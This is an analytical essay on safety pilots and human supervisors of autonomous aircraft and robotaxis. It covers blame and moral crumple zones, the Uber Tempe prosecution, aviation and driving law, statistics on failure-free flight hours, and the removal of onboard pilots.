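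Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, which reproduces part of an Observer column, applies the term to the safety driver in Tempe, the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France airliner. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open, but a control panel light led the operators to think it had closed. In the 2009 Air France crash, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected at night over the Atlantic, and the crew then stalled the aircraft. In both cases, people made serious mistakes after equipment had misled them or left them with a problem at short notice.

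Blame can fall on the safety pilot without anyone planning it, because the pilot's actions take place in the last few seconds before an accident and may be on video. Dozens of engineers may have made the decisions that left the pilot so little time, over several years, and those decisions are much harder to summarize in a news report.

The term "moral crumple zone" needs care because it implies that blame has gone to the wrong person. Anyone who uses it first needs to know how much control that person had. Otherwise, it could excuse a pilot who simply neglected the job. Well-known accidents also can't show how often blame falls unfairly, and in some of them the pilot or driver did not take most of the blame. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, some commentators faulted the pilots, but most of the blame eventually fell on Boeing, which agreed in 2021 to pay more than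 $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised nearly the opposite worry in 2004. If a machine learns its behaviour, its makers may be unable to predict what it will do and its users unable to control it, so perhaps nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm. Matthias called this a responsibility gap. The two worries are compatible, because if nobody deserves most of the blame, people may be more inclined to give it to whoever was sitting in the vehicle.

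### The prosecution of the Uber driver

Prosecutors treated Uber and its safety driver very differently after the Tempe crash. The county prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another Arizona county to avoid a conflict of interest. Polk (2019), that county's chief prosecutor, replied in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that Polk's office did not explain why, so it is unclear whether she thought that Uber had behaved acceptably, that the evidence was too weak, or that Arizona's criminal law did not make a company liable for decisions of this kind.

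Polk sent the question of the driver's responsibility back to the first county. She also recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driving seat "would or should have seen", and when, because she thought the collision video was probably inaccurate. Polk was right to recommend this analysis, because it tests whether the driver could have prevented the harm instead of assuming so because the driver had a brake pedal.

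Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020, and DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reports that she pleaded not guilty. According to the television station KTNV, the charge carried at least a year in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday (2023) reports that a court could later reduce the conviction to a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

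The prosecutor told the judge that the driver had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. The defence asked for six months of unsupervised probation and said Uber should share the blame, arguing that a crash was bound to happen eventually once the company had put her in the car without a second employee. Her lawyers also disputed what she had been looking at, saying that the television show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she read a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone on her knee.

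If the lawyers were right, the driver was still not watching the road, but Uber would share some of the blame for giving her another task, or at least another screen, to attend to. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided between the two accounts.

Only the driver was convicted of a crime, but Uber also faced consequences. Fortune (2019) reports that the company settled with the victim's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona, where the governor had banned it from continuing. Uber sold its self-driving division to Aurora at the end of 2020.

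The case partly supports Elish's argument. Uber had chosen to use one person per car, limit the emergency braking and review few of the videos of its drivers, and prosecutors punished none of these decisions. But the driver deserved some blame for a long and avoidable lapse. The NTSB estimated that an attentive person would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It still seems unfair that the criminal law dealt only with her, when other people's decisions had made a lapse like hers both likely and deadly.

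### One person in command

Under section 91.3 of the US Federal Aviation Regulations, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and has final authority over it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, that pilot may break any of the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires, but must explain the decision in writing if the FAA asks.

People other than the pilot in command also have duties. An airline dispatcher plans flights from an office and, as the FAA explains in the Federal Register, is jointly responsible with the pilot in command for scheduled flights. The dispatcher can stop a flight from leaving, but once it is in the air the pilot in command makes the final decision. Every pilot must also avoid operating an aircraft carelessly or recklessly, so a safety pilot who ignored an obvious danger could lose their licence even if they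 were not in command.

The American rule gives the power to break rules in an emergency to the pilot in command. This is awkward when that pilot is on the ground, because the safety pilot on board may have to dive out of an assigned altitude to avoid another aircraft. The FAA's policy on optionally piloted aircraft avoids the problem by keeping the pilot in command on board. If command is on the ground, as in Joby's normal operation, the company should settle the matter before take-off, for example by having the remote pilot authorise the safety pilot in advance to take any emergency action without asking. Command could also pass to the safety pilot at takeover, but then both pilots need to know exactly when takeover occurs.

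ICAO's international standards for aircraft whose pilots are on the ground form Part IV of Annex 6 to the treaty on civil aviation. standart.aero's *Operation of Aircraft. Part IV. International Operations* gives 26 November 2026 as the date they became applicable. A company flying such aircraft between countries needs a special operator certificate, according to ICAO's magazine, Uniting Aviation. ICAO keeps the pilot in command but allows that person to sit at a control station. The related standards for certifying the aircraft cover cargo flights and aerial work, and ICAO's president, quoted in Freight News, left passenger aircraft for later.

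The ICAO standards don't bind companies directly. Each country has to put them into its own law or tell ICAO how its rules differ. The standards also apply only to international flights, so they would not have covered Joby's crossing of the United States.

Shipping has a similar tradition, in which the master is responsible for the ship. Countries negotiating a code for autonomous ships at the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, agreed to keep a human master for every ship. The master may be ashore but must be able to intervene. A ship may have several masters in turn on one voyage, as long as only one is responsible at a time. The organisation planned a voluntary code for May 2026 and a binding one to take effect in 2032.

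Naming one person as responsible helps in an emergency, when there is no time for a group to decide. It works less well for assigning blame afterwards, because a remote pilot in command may have no control stick, outdated weather information and a safety pilot they have never met. The law can still hold that person responsible for the flight, so the company owes them enough information and control to take on that responsibility.

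### Rules that give the duty to a company

The FAA has proposed a quite different rule, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their crew's sight. It would cover flights at or below 400 feet by drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, so it would not apply to a Caravan. The rule is not yet law. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the White House had been reviewing the final version since July and that the legal deadline was 7 December.

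Part 108 would replace the pilot in command with two jobs for its larger or riskier operations. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes an operations supervisor, who is responsible for overall safety, security and staff training, and flight coordinators, who oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The current rules for small drones require a certified remote pilot, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

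DroneUp, a drone delivery company, "unequivocally opposes" dropping the remote pilot and considers the term "flight coordinator" too vague. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), companies and trade groups commented that the rule would remove human intervention as a last protection, because coordinators would send high-level commands instead of flying the drone.

A coordinator could tell a drone to land or turn back, which is often better than having someone unfamiliar with the flight try to steer it over a delayed link. But if the drone's software can't carry out the command, the coordinator has no other way to intervene. The FAA would then be relying on the drone's design and on keeping the risk to people below it small.

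Part 108 at least matches the supervisor's responsibility to what that person can influence. Someone who oversees a whole fleet can't prevent a particular crash in its last five seconds, but can hire enough coordinators and stop flights in bad weather. But the supervisor could become a new moral crumple zone if a company puts one employee's name on the safety documents without giving that employee the money, staff or authority to keep the fleet safe.

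Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company, usually the manufacturer, is responsible for how an approved self-driving car drives. If the car can drive itself for only part of a journey, the person in the driving seat is called the user-in-charge. That person generally can't be guilty of an offence resulting from how the car drove itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car can complete a journey without a user-in-charge, a licensed company must oversee it.

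In Britain, a self-driving car may signal the user-in-charge to take over, and that person's legal protection ends when the time allowed for the takeover runs out. The car must give them enough time to prepare and must stay safe if they don't respond. These rules put a version of the time budget into law, since a person who has been allowed to stop watching can't be blamed for missing something the car never alerted them to. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

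These protections apply only to cars the government has approved as self-driving. A safety driver testing an unapproved car on a British road would be in much the same position as the driver in Tempe, because the safety driver is responsible under ordinary driving law for watching the road. This is reasonable while the car is unproven, but the safety driver faces more legal risk than a customer who later uses the finished car.

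Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a human technical supervisor, who can switch off the autonomous function and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. The supervisor is mostly a remote assistant who can also stop the vehicle. The vehicle's keeper, usually a company, must insure the supervisor against claims. Keepers in Germany are also generally liable for injuries their vehicles cause even if they did nothing wrong, so an injured cyclist doesn't have to prove that a particular person at a console was careless.

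Since December 2025, Germany has had separate rules for remote driving that let a person drive a car from a distance in approved areas with nobody at the wheel. The law treats that remote person as the driver. Approving a vehicle's plan and steering the vehicle carry different duties, so a German company has to know which of the two its employee is doing at any moment.

### Design rules that mention a pilot

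Many rules about how an aircraft must be built also assume a pilot on board. Part 23, the American design standard for smaller aeroplanes, refers repeatedly to the "pilot" and "flightcrew". A company that builds an aircraft with an empty cockpit could wait years for the FAA to rewrite Part 23. Cook, Dietrich and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 “Pilot” and “Flightcrew” Requirements*, argue that a rewrite is mostly unnecessary. Their paper, published that May by the standards body ASTM International, proposes identifying the hazard each rule was meant to prevent and then showing that the new aircraft prevents it too.

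For example, a rule may require a fire extinguisher that the pilot can reach without leaving the seat. The rule is meant to ensure that a fire can be put out, so the company can test a system that detects and extinguishes fires automatically. Other rules require that the aircraft be flyable without exceptional skill. These rules are partly meant to ensure that the aircraft performs as its manual states, so the company can show that the automated system repeatedly takes off within the stated distance in all the conditions it is approved for.

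About 40% of the relevant rules concern the information people receive and the commands they give. Cook and colleagues apply these rules to whoever has the duty, wherever that person is. Anyone who helps to operate the aircraft must have the information and control the job requires. This is a sensible condition both for designing a control station and for holding a person responsible.

Removing the pilot also changes how reliable the equipment has to be. Engineers classify each failure by how bad its consequences would be, and an onboard pilot who can deal with it may make it less serious. In an example from Cook and colleagues, a failure counts as minor because of the pilot, so engineers may allow it a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the same failure would destroy the aircraft with nobody aboard to respond, the limit becomes 1 in 10 million. Cook and colleagues reject a suggestion to make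 every limit ten times stricter for uncrewed aircraft. They consider it arbitrary because reclassifying the failure in their example already makes its limit 10,000 times stricter.

The same figures can show how reliable a company may be expecting its pilot to be. If a failure happens at the first rate and destroys the aircraft whenever the pilot misses it, the pilot must catch all but one in 10,000 of these failures to keep losses within the second rate. A person who has watched a nearly faultless machine for hours is unlikely to be that reliable. After a crash, investigators could look up which failures the company had expected the pilot to catch and check whether anyone could have caught them.

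The paper acknowledges an important gap. A company has to list everything the aircraft must be able to do, but the industry has no agreed method for proving that the list is complete when weather, traffic and other conditions can combine in so many ways. Pilots do useful things that nobody thought to write down, such as noticing an odd smell. Several contributors also work for companies, including Joby, Wisk and Reliable Robotics, that would benefit from using the existing rules, though this doesn't make their reasoning wrong.

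Cook and colleagues deliberately leave out command authority and pilot qualifications, so an aircraft could meet every design rule before anyone had decided who was in command of it.

### When each expects the other to act

Suppose an aircraft is cruising with a remote pilot in command and a safety pilot on board. Both see a warning that the engine's oil pressure is falling. The nearest airport is behind the aircraft and will be out of gliding range in four minutes. The safety pilot expects the remote pilot to send a new route, because the remote pilot always handles the route. The remote pilot expects the safety pilot to turn back, because the safety pilot can hear the engine. Neither says anything, and after five minutes the engine stops. The aircraft lands in a field and injures a farm worker.

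If the company's manual makes the remote pilot responsible for diversions, the remote pilot failed at an assigned task. If it assigns them only to "the crew", the company never gave the task to a particular person. Either way, the remote pilot had final authority and was therefore responsible for making sure that somebody acted. Believing that the safety pilot would turn back is a poor defence, because the remote pilot could have asked.

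The farm worker would probably claim against the company, because an employer is generally liable for its employees' carelessness at work and is more likely to be able to pay. The FAA could act against either pilot's licence.

Either pilot could have prevented the accident alone, so neither is half as much to blame because the other could have prevented it too. They had four minutes, and asking "are you turning back?" takes two seconds. If they'd had only five seconds, there would have been no time to ask, and more of the blame would belong to the company for leaving the matter open.

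A company can largely prevent this by setting a default. Whoever sees the warning reports it, and the pilot in command answers with a decision. If no answer comes within, say, 15 seconds, the safety pilot turns towards the airport. The turn does no great harm if the remote pilot was about to send the same route.

### The crew that let the aircraft land itself

On 20 December 2025, the pilots of a Beechcraft King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, had working controls and plenty of time to use them, but chose not to. The aircraft had Garmin's Autoland, a system that finds an airport and lands there if the pilot can't. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports that the aircraft was being repositioned from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers on board.

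The cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. At that height, a person without extra oxygen can soon become confused and then unconscious. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said in a statement quoted by The Air Current that the emergency descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically when the cabin air became too thin. The pilots immediately put on oxygen masks, then decided to leave Autoland engaged. It landed the aircraft near Denver while broadcasting by radio that the pilot was incapacitated.

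The company defended this by citing the pilot in command's authority to break rules in an emergency. It also told King Air Magazine that the pilots were ready to take over if the system went wrong. For the rest of the flight they were in effect safety pilots, except that one of them also had final authority.

There is a good case for the pilots' decision to leave the Garmin system in control. Buffalo River explained that the aircraft was over mountains, in icing conditions and weather that required flying by instruments. Nobody knew why the cabin had lost pressure, and the crew could either let the system do everything or switch it off. A person short of oxygen may feel well while making bad choices, so a pilot who has just been through a loss of pressure has some reason to distrust their judgement. The aircraft was already descending towards a suitable airport. Taking over would have added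 work, and the pilots could still do it later.

The case against leaving Autoland engaged is strongest for the end of the flight. Once the aircraft was low enough for the pilots to breathe without masks, they could presumably have flown an ordinary instrument approach, while Autoland had never landed an aircraft in a real emergency. The radio announcement was also false. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes the FAA as saying that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control, so controllers had good reason to believe the announcement and assume that nobody aboard could fly the aircraft.

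If the aircraft had crashed, the argument for blaming the safety pilot would have been much stronger than in most cases, because the pilot in command had an override, many minutes to use it, and the legal duty to decide. But if Autoland had flown correctly until it made a sudden error just above the runway, nobody could have corrected the error in time. Blame should then depend on whether it was reasonable, several minutes earlier, to trust a certified system that was working properly, and it probably was.

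The outcome shouldn't change that answer, though in practice it nearly always does. Philosophers call this moral luck. According to AIN, Buffalo River praised its pilots for "exceptional judgment". If the plane had crashed, many people would have seen the same decision as two professionals watching a machine fly them into the ground.

Walsh (2026) reports in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* that the system is now on more than 2,500 aircraft, so more crews will have to make this choice. If it continues to land safely, the expectation may eventually reverse, so that a pilot who switches it off in an emergency and then crashes has to explain that decision.

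## When a safety pilot can be removed

Companies that want to fly without a safety pilot often cite long records in which the pilot never touched the controls, such as Joby's crossing of the United States. These records are useful, but they prove much less than most people would expect.

### The rule of three

If an aircraft has dangerous failures at random, at an average rate of r per hour, the chance that it flies n hours without one is e^(−rn). An aircraft that averages one dangerous failure every 100 hours therefore has a 37% chance of flying its first 100 hours without any. If it does, an observer could not tell it from a much safer aircraft by those hours alone.

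To find out how bad an aircraft could still be after a clean record, statisticians look for the failure rate at which such a record would be a one-in-20 stroke of luck:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3 ÷ n

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n per hour after n hours with no failure. The bound isn't an estimate of the true rate, because a perfect aircraft would have the same bound after the same number of hours.

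Joby Aviation said the J208 had made more than 400 flights and flown 800 automated hours by September 2026, but did not say how often a safety pilot had stepped in. If no interventions were necessary in those hours, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about one per 270 hours (800 ÷ 3). With three necessary interventions, it would rise to about one per 100 hours.

Human pilots do much better than either figure. American general aviation, which covers most flying outside the airlines and the armed forces, had about one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours in 2019, according to the NTSB. Showing that an aircraft fails less often than that would take 300,000 hours without a failure, or 375 times Joby's total. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year, would need three years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours.

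This comparison is too harsh in one respect, because many failures that require a pilot to step in would not kill anyone if there were no pilot. If only one in 100 would, 3,000 hours in which the pilot never needed to step in would be enough to show a fatal accident rate below one per 100,000 hours. But the company would have to justify the one-in-100 figure with evidence beyond its flight hours. The comparison is also too lenient, because general aviation includes weekend pilots and a cargo company should have to match professionals.

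### What the rule assumes

The rule of three treats all n hours as trials of the same aircraft, so the software must not change in any way that matters. Fortune (2020) reports that Xwing had flown a Caravan autonomously by August 2020, with a pilot on board. If Joby's 800 hours go back that far, they probably cover many versions of the software, and a change that fixes one fault can introduce another. A company should count only the hours since the last important change, or show why the earlier hours still apply.

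The conditions also have to resemble those of future flights. Hours flown in clear Californian weather are poor evidence of how the aircraft will perform in ice. Cruise hours say little about landings, because a long ocean flight includes only one. Failures that happen on landing are better measured per landing than per hour. After 400 landings without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 133.

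Choosing a run of failure-free hours after the event makes the bound on the failure rate too optimistic. Clouse reports that the flights in the Hawaii exercise needed no manual inputs. Joby Aviation logged more than 40 flight hours for the exercise, including the journey there and back, and the crossing added perhaps 20 more. If all 60 hours were failure-free, the bound would be one failure per 20 hours, but it would be valid only if nobody had picked those hours because they went well.

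Finally, a failure is counted only if somebody notices it. If the software misses another aircraft that happens to pass a mile away, the safety pilot has no reason to step in, and the flight is recorded as having no failures.

For failures that would destroy the aircraft, flight hours without a failure are never enough evidence on their own. Demonstrating the limit that Cook and colleagues mention, one failure in 10 million hours, would take 30 million failure-free hours. Engineers instead test the parts, calculate how likely they are to fail together, and inject faults in simulators and in flight. They then use flight hours to check this analysis. If it predicts one dangerous failure in 10 million hours and one happens in the first 800, the analysis is almost certainly wrong.

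### Why interventions are a poor measure

Counting interventions can make a system look worse than it is. The Ribbit test pilots sometimes taxied by hand because the software braked more gently than they liked. In August 2025 Reliable Robotics tested collision warnings by flying its Caravan and a Cessna 182 towards each other near Hollister, California. The safety pilot took control shortly after each closest approach, as the test plan required. A simple count would include dozens of interventions from those flights, even if the autopilot made no mistakes.

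The intervention count can also make a system look better than it is. A safety pilot may miss a failure, or see one and decide to wait, and the flight may still end safely. The remote pilot may prevent trouble by sending a new route, which doesn't count as a control input in the cockpit. If a company praises pilots for flights without interventions, they may hesitate when they should act.

Even when a safety pilot is right to take over, doing so removes some evidence of how the software would have performed. If the pilot takes over because the aircraft is drifting left at 200 feet, nobody can observe whether the software would have corrected the drift or missed the runway.

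Engineers can try to find out what would have happened without the pilot's takeover by replaying the event in a simulator. They load the aircraft's recorded position, speed and sensor data, start just before the takeover, and let the software continue in place of the pilot. A model of the aircraft then calculates where the software's commands would have taken it.

Waymo published results from this method for its robotaxis in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), which covers 6.1 million miles with a safety driver and 65,000 miles without one. The cars had 18 real collisions or minor contacts. Simulations indicated that another 29 would have happened if the safety drivers had not taken over, so counting only real contacts would have missed more than half of the total.

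Replays become less reliable the further the simulated path moves from the real one. The cameras recorded the view only from the aircraft's actual path, so the simulator has to generate the view from anywhere else. It also has to predict what other people would have done, such as whether an approaching pilot would have turned away. A replay also may not reproduce an equipment fault, such as a loose connector.

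The tests at Hollister show that good results in a simulator may not carry over to flight. Reliable Robotics first connected the real flight equipment to simulated traffic, and after some repairs the warnings were timely and appropriate. In flight, they were often late or wrong. The simulator had supplied good position data, but in flight the equipment mostly received replies from an older type of transponder that did not indicate the other aircraft's direction, and the distances were often wrong by thousands of feet. The simulator tests had also not revealed that software for that type of transponder was missing, because nobody had simulated one.

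### Replacing the pilot's other jobs

Even a safety pilot who never overrides anything does useful work. A company has to find a replacement for each part of it:

| What the safety pilot does | Possible replacement | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for other aircraft | Radar and transponder receivers, with software that warns the remote pilot or steers | The radar loses an aircraft, or the warning comes too late |
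| Talks to controllers if necessary | A remote pilot speaking through the aircraft's radio | The control link fails |
| Spots debris, animals or vehicles on a runway | Cameras on the aircraft, and inspections by airport staff | Something moves on to the runway after the last check |
| Notices smells, vibration and odd noises | Smoke, temperature and vibration sensors | Sensors miss a problem that nobody designed them to detect |
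| Judges the weather ahead by eye | Weather radar, cameras and reports from the ground | The information is out of date |
| Chooses where to land if the link fails | A lost-link plan | The plan no longer suits the situation |
| Deals with an aircraft that stops on a taxiway | Ground staff who know how to move it | The aircraft has diverted to an airport without them |

Looking for other aircraft is probably the safety pilot's hardest job to replace. NASA notes that FAA rules require pilots to see and avoid traffic from inside the cockpit. An aircraft with no pilot aboard therefore needs a technical substitute that the FAA accepts.

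Reliable Robotics tested one such substitute at Hollister, under a contract with the FAA. A ground radar tracked nearby aircraft and radioed their positions to the Caravan. Onboard software combined these with transponder replies and sent warnings and suggested manoeuvres to the remote pilot, about 50 miles away. The software could not control the aircraft, and the remote pilot had instructions not to follow its suggestions. After each encounter, the remote pilot recorded whether the suggestions would have helped.

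This was a good way to test a replacement, because the safety pilot could keep the aircraft safe without hiding the replacement's mistakes. There were plenty of them. The remote pilot judged that a warning was necessary in 31 encounters, with these results:

- The system gave no warning in four.
- It gave appropriate guidance in 21, or 67.7%.
- Its response was too late in eight, or 25.8%, and somewhat late in another six.

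In one encounter, the guidance would have sent the Caravan towards high ground. The radar also failed to detect a small drone, even after the team fitted the drone with a reflector that should have made it look about as large as a light aircraft. The radio link delivered 91.6% of its messages to the aircraft, but Reliable Robotics had calculated that it needed 98.2%. When the link dropped, other aircraft could disappear from the remote pilot's screen.

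These results come from prototypes, which were tested to find such problems. The link reached 98.2% on the last three days, after a software update, but by then the aircraft was no longer flying the approach where most of the dropouts had happened. The ratings are based on a remote pilot's opinion of each encounter and don't measure collisions. Still, a safety pilot who failed to give useful help in a third of such encounters would not keep the job, and the replacement should meet at least the same standard.

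Reliable Robotics tested its system again in 2026. According to Albuquerque International Sunport's *Reliable Robotics, City of Albuquerque Aviation Department Partner to Enhance Aviation Safety* (2026), the system now includes the company's own radar and resolves traffic conflicts autonomously. Results from the newer tests would be a better guide to whether the Caravan is ready to fly without someone on board watching for other aircraft.

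### An empty cockpit and a return to two pilots

Reliable Robotics had flown the Caravan with no one on board almost two years before the Hollister tests. On 21 November 2023 it taxied, took off, flew a pattern around the same airport and landed in about 12 minutes. Aviation Week reports that a remote pilot supervised from Mountain View, with visual observers on the ground and four FAA inspectors present. The remote pilot also handled all the radio calls, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uncrewed Cargo Plane Makes FAA-Approved Test Flight* (2023).

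AIN (2023) reports that, to limit the risk, the FAA required the company to publish a notice to other pilots and keep the aircraft inside a set boundary, within sight of the observers. The observers therefore took over the safety pilot's lookout, an arrangement that would be impractical on a 200-mile cargo route.

By the rule of three, 12 minutes without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that the aircraft fails less than once every four minutes. The FAA evidently relied on other evidence. In AOPA's *Flying without a pilot*, the company's chief executive, Robert Rose, said the company had discussed the safety analysis and procedures extensively with the agency. The company released a cockpit video but does not appear to have published the analysis.

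A safety pilot was back on board in November 2024, when the Caravan flew at Hollister for NASA with a remote pilot directing it from Mountain View. These flights tested whether a ground radar could help a remote pilot avoid other aircraft, whereas the earlier aim had been to show that the Caravan could fly with no one on board. NASA's initial finding was only that the radar had monitored the airspace during taxi, take-off and landing and that its data had reached the remote pilot. A safety pilot and a test engineer were both aboard during the August 2025 tests.

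Bringing the pilot back was sensible because a test with another aircraft flying towards the Caravan is much riskier than a short flight alone. It shows that a company can be ready to remove the pilot for one kind of flight but not another. Reliable Robotics wrote in September 2025 that it had not applied for a certification project for flights with nobody on board, partly because several key technologies were still unvalidated.

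In October 2026 the Caravan flew at Albuquerque's main airport, which military and civilian traffic share (Daleo, 2026, *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*). That is a more demanding place than Hollister. But *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* (Ryan, 2026) notes that the FAA did not specify how long the flight lasted or whether a safety pilot was aboard. Without those two facts, outsiders can't tell whether the company had taken another step towards removing the pilot or had repeated an earlier step in busier airspace.

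### The federal trials

The Albuquerque flight was part of the FAA's Integration Pilot Program, a set of trials that lets companies fly new kinds of aircraft before the agency has certified them. Daleo (2026) reports in *DOT's 26-State Electric and Autonomous Aircraft Trials Officially Begin* that the trials started in July 2026 and should last at least three years. The government plans to use the data to write new rules.

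Only some of the trial flights test whether an aircraft can fly without a pilot aboard. Beta Technologies opened the trials by carrying manufactured organs in an electric aeroplane, and in August Ampaire flew a hybrid-electric one in Utah. The FAA (2026) announced the first remotely piloted flight on 31 August. Elroy, which develops cargo aircraft without a cockpit, made the flight in Louisiana. Such an aircraft has no onboard safety pilot to remove, so Elroy has to limit the risk from the beginning by choosing where and how the aircraft flies. Joby's J208, by contrast, carried a safety pilot on its tour of states taking part in the trials.

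So far, the announcements mostly show that flights took place. The trials could produce much better evidence if the FAA required every company to report the same things: hours and landings for each software version, who was aboard, every intervention and its reason, and every lost link. A single definition of an intervention would also help, because otherwise a company that reports every cautious takeover will look worse than one that reports only emergencies.

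### The Army's Black Hawk

The US Army can choose for each flight whether to put a crew in its new experimental Black Hawk, the UH-60MX, which Sikorsky delivered in March 2026. The helicopter grew out of an older optionally piloted Black Hawk. The Aviationist's *U.S. Army Receives DARPA’s Optionally Piloted H-60Mx Black Hawk* (2026) reports that the older aircraft made supervised autonomous flights and then flights with nobody aboard in 2021 and 2022. DARPA (2026) says the empty helicopter completed a whole mission, from pre-flight checks to landing, and handled simulated failures.

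In August 2025, a National Guard soldier who was not a trained pilot directed the older helicopter from a tablet during an exercise in Michigan. Pilots may have been back on board as a precaution, according to The Aviationist. If so, the Army had good reason, because having a non-pilot give the commands was new, and the helicopter was carrying loads slung beneath it and practising medical evacuations.

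Sikorsky and DARPA led the work before the delivery. The Army's own test pilots and engineers will now test how well people can control the helicopter from the ground and how well it performs missions alone. JBSA News' *Army Aviation takes major leap with delivery of first autonomous-ready Black Hawk* (2026) already calls the technology "a reliable system", although these tests are meant to establish whether it is reliable.

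The published evidence is thin. Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky Completes Integration of MATRIX Autonomy Suite* (2026) reports "hundreds of flight hours" on the older helicopter but doesn't give the number of failures or interventions. If "hundreds" means between 200 and 900 hours, with no failures or interventions, the bound on the failure rate would lie between one per 67 hours and one per 300. The UH-60MX itself has only a short record, because engineers fitted its new electronic flight controls in 2025.

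The Army may reasonably accept a higher failure rate than a cargo company. If enemy fire is likely to destroy a helicopter, removing the crew can save lives even if the helicopter crashes more often without them. That argument doesn't apply to a training flight over a town, so permission to fly without a crew should depend on the mission. Sikorsky is also developing the U-Hawk, a version of the Black Hawk with no cockpit, so pilots can't be put back on board if tests go badly. AIN's *U.S. Army Receives First Optionally Piloted UH-60MX Black Hawk Helicopter* (2026) reports that the U-Hawk's first flights were due later that year.

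### From the driver's seat to a remote centre

Robotaxi companies have removed people in smaller steps. Each step reduces how much the person supervising the car can override, as well as how much they can see. An employee in the passenger seat can often only stop the car, and a remote assistant usually can't even stop it immediately.

Waymo began testing cars with nobody in the driver's seat in Arizona in 2017, at first with an employee riding elsewhere in the car. It opened a service without staff in the car to the public in October 2020, the month it published the collisions and simulations described above. The 6.1 million miles in that data were too few to show that its cars killed fewer people than human drivers do. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death, while 6.1 million miles without a death give an upper bound of one death per two million miles. Waymo relied instead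 on minor collisions, which happen often enough to measure. This works if a car that has few minor collisions also has few deadly ones, which is plausible but not certain.

Later evidence is much stronger because it comes from cars with no human driver to intervene. In 2025 Waymo's researchers published a study of 56.7 million driverless miles, which found far fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Aviation can't easily copy this approach because autonomous aircraft fly far fewer hours than robotaxis drive, and light aircraft seldom have accidents as minor as a scraped bumper.

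Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, followed the full sequence in San Francisco. In late 2020 it moved its employee to the passenger seat, where they could stop the car but not steer it, and it later ran cars without an employee inside. In October 2023 another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, but its software misjudged the type of collision and pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. A person inside might not have prevented the impact, but would probably have realised that she was under the car and kept it still. Recognising what has just happened is therefore another of that person's jobs that a company has to replace, and one it could easily overlook. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors closed the service in 2024.

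Tesla started its public robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the passenger seat. When it added motorway trips that autumn, it moved the monitors on those trips to the driver's seat, where they could steer. That was a good decision, given the higher speeds. In January 2026 Tesla began carrying some passengers with no monitor in the car. That decision is hard to assess because Tesla does not appear to have published how often its monitors intervened or what would have happened if they hadn't.

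### Whether a pilot can stay too long

Removing the safety pilot from a cargo flight can reduce total deaths even if it makes crashes more likely, because the pilot is no longer aboard. In a hypothetical example, an aircraft with a pilot aboard crashes ten times in one million flight hours, and each crash kills the pilot and an average of 0.1 people on the ground, for a total of 11 deaths. Without a pilot, it crashes 20 times over the same hours but kills only two people. If the aircraft also carried four passengers, and every crash killed them all, removing the pilot would increase deaths from 51 to 82.

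The problem with this argument is that removing the pilot shifts risk to people on the ground. In the cargo example, it saves ten pilots but raises deaths on the ground from one to two. Unlike pilots, people under the route did not choose the risk and are not paid for it. A regulator could accept this exchange over an ocean or a desert but refuse it over a suburb.

Safety pilots can also cause accidents by stepping in when nothing is wrong. As the software improves, they have fewer real failures to catch, but they may take over needlessly as often as before. Suppose a pilot catches 90% of dangerous mistakes on landing, takes over needlessly on 1% of landings, and crashes in one of every 10,000 needless takeovers. Needless takeovers then cause one crash per million landings. Removing the pilot makes landings safer only once the software makes fewer than about one dangerous mistake in 900,000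 landings. If boredom cuts the share of mistakes the pilot catches to 10%, that threshold rises to one in 100,000.

A company would still need 300,000 clean landings to show from flights alone that it had passed even the easier of those two thresholds, and Joby has made about 400 flights. The argument that a safety pilot eventually becomes a hazard is sound, but none of these aircraft programmes has published evidence that it has reached that point.

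A more immediate problem is that a safety pilot can give a team false confidence. Engineers may leave a fault in place because the pilot is there to catch it, and managers may approve harder flights for the same reason. Uber, for example, restricted emergency braking and relied on a driver. Removing the driver would have forced Uber to deal with the braking first, but Uber could also have done that and kept the driver.

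A company can avoid most of the false comfort by leaving the safety pilot out of its safety analysis. It would first have to show that the aircraft is acceptably safe with the cockpit empty. It would then fly with a pilot, in case of failures nobody had predicted, until the flight record supports the analysis. If the pilot keeps finding new failures, the analysis is incomplete and the pilot should stay.
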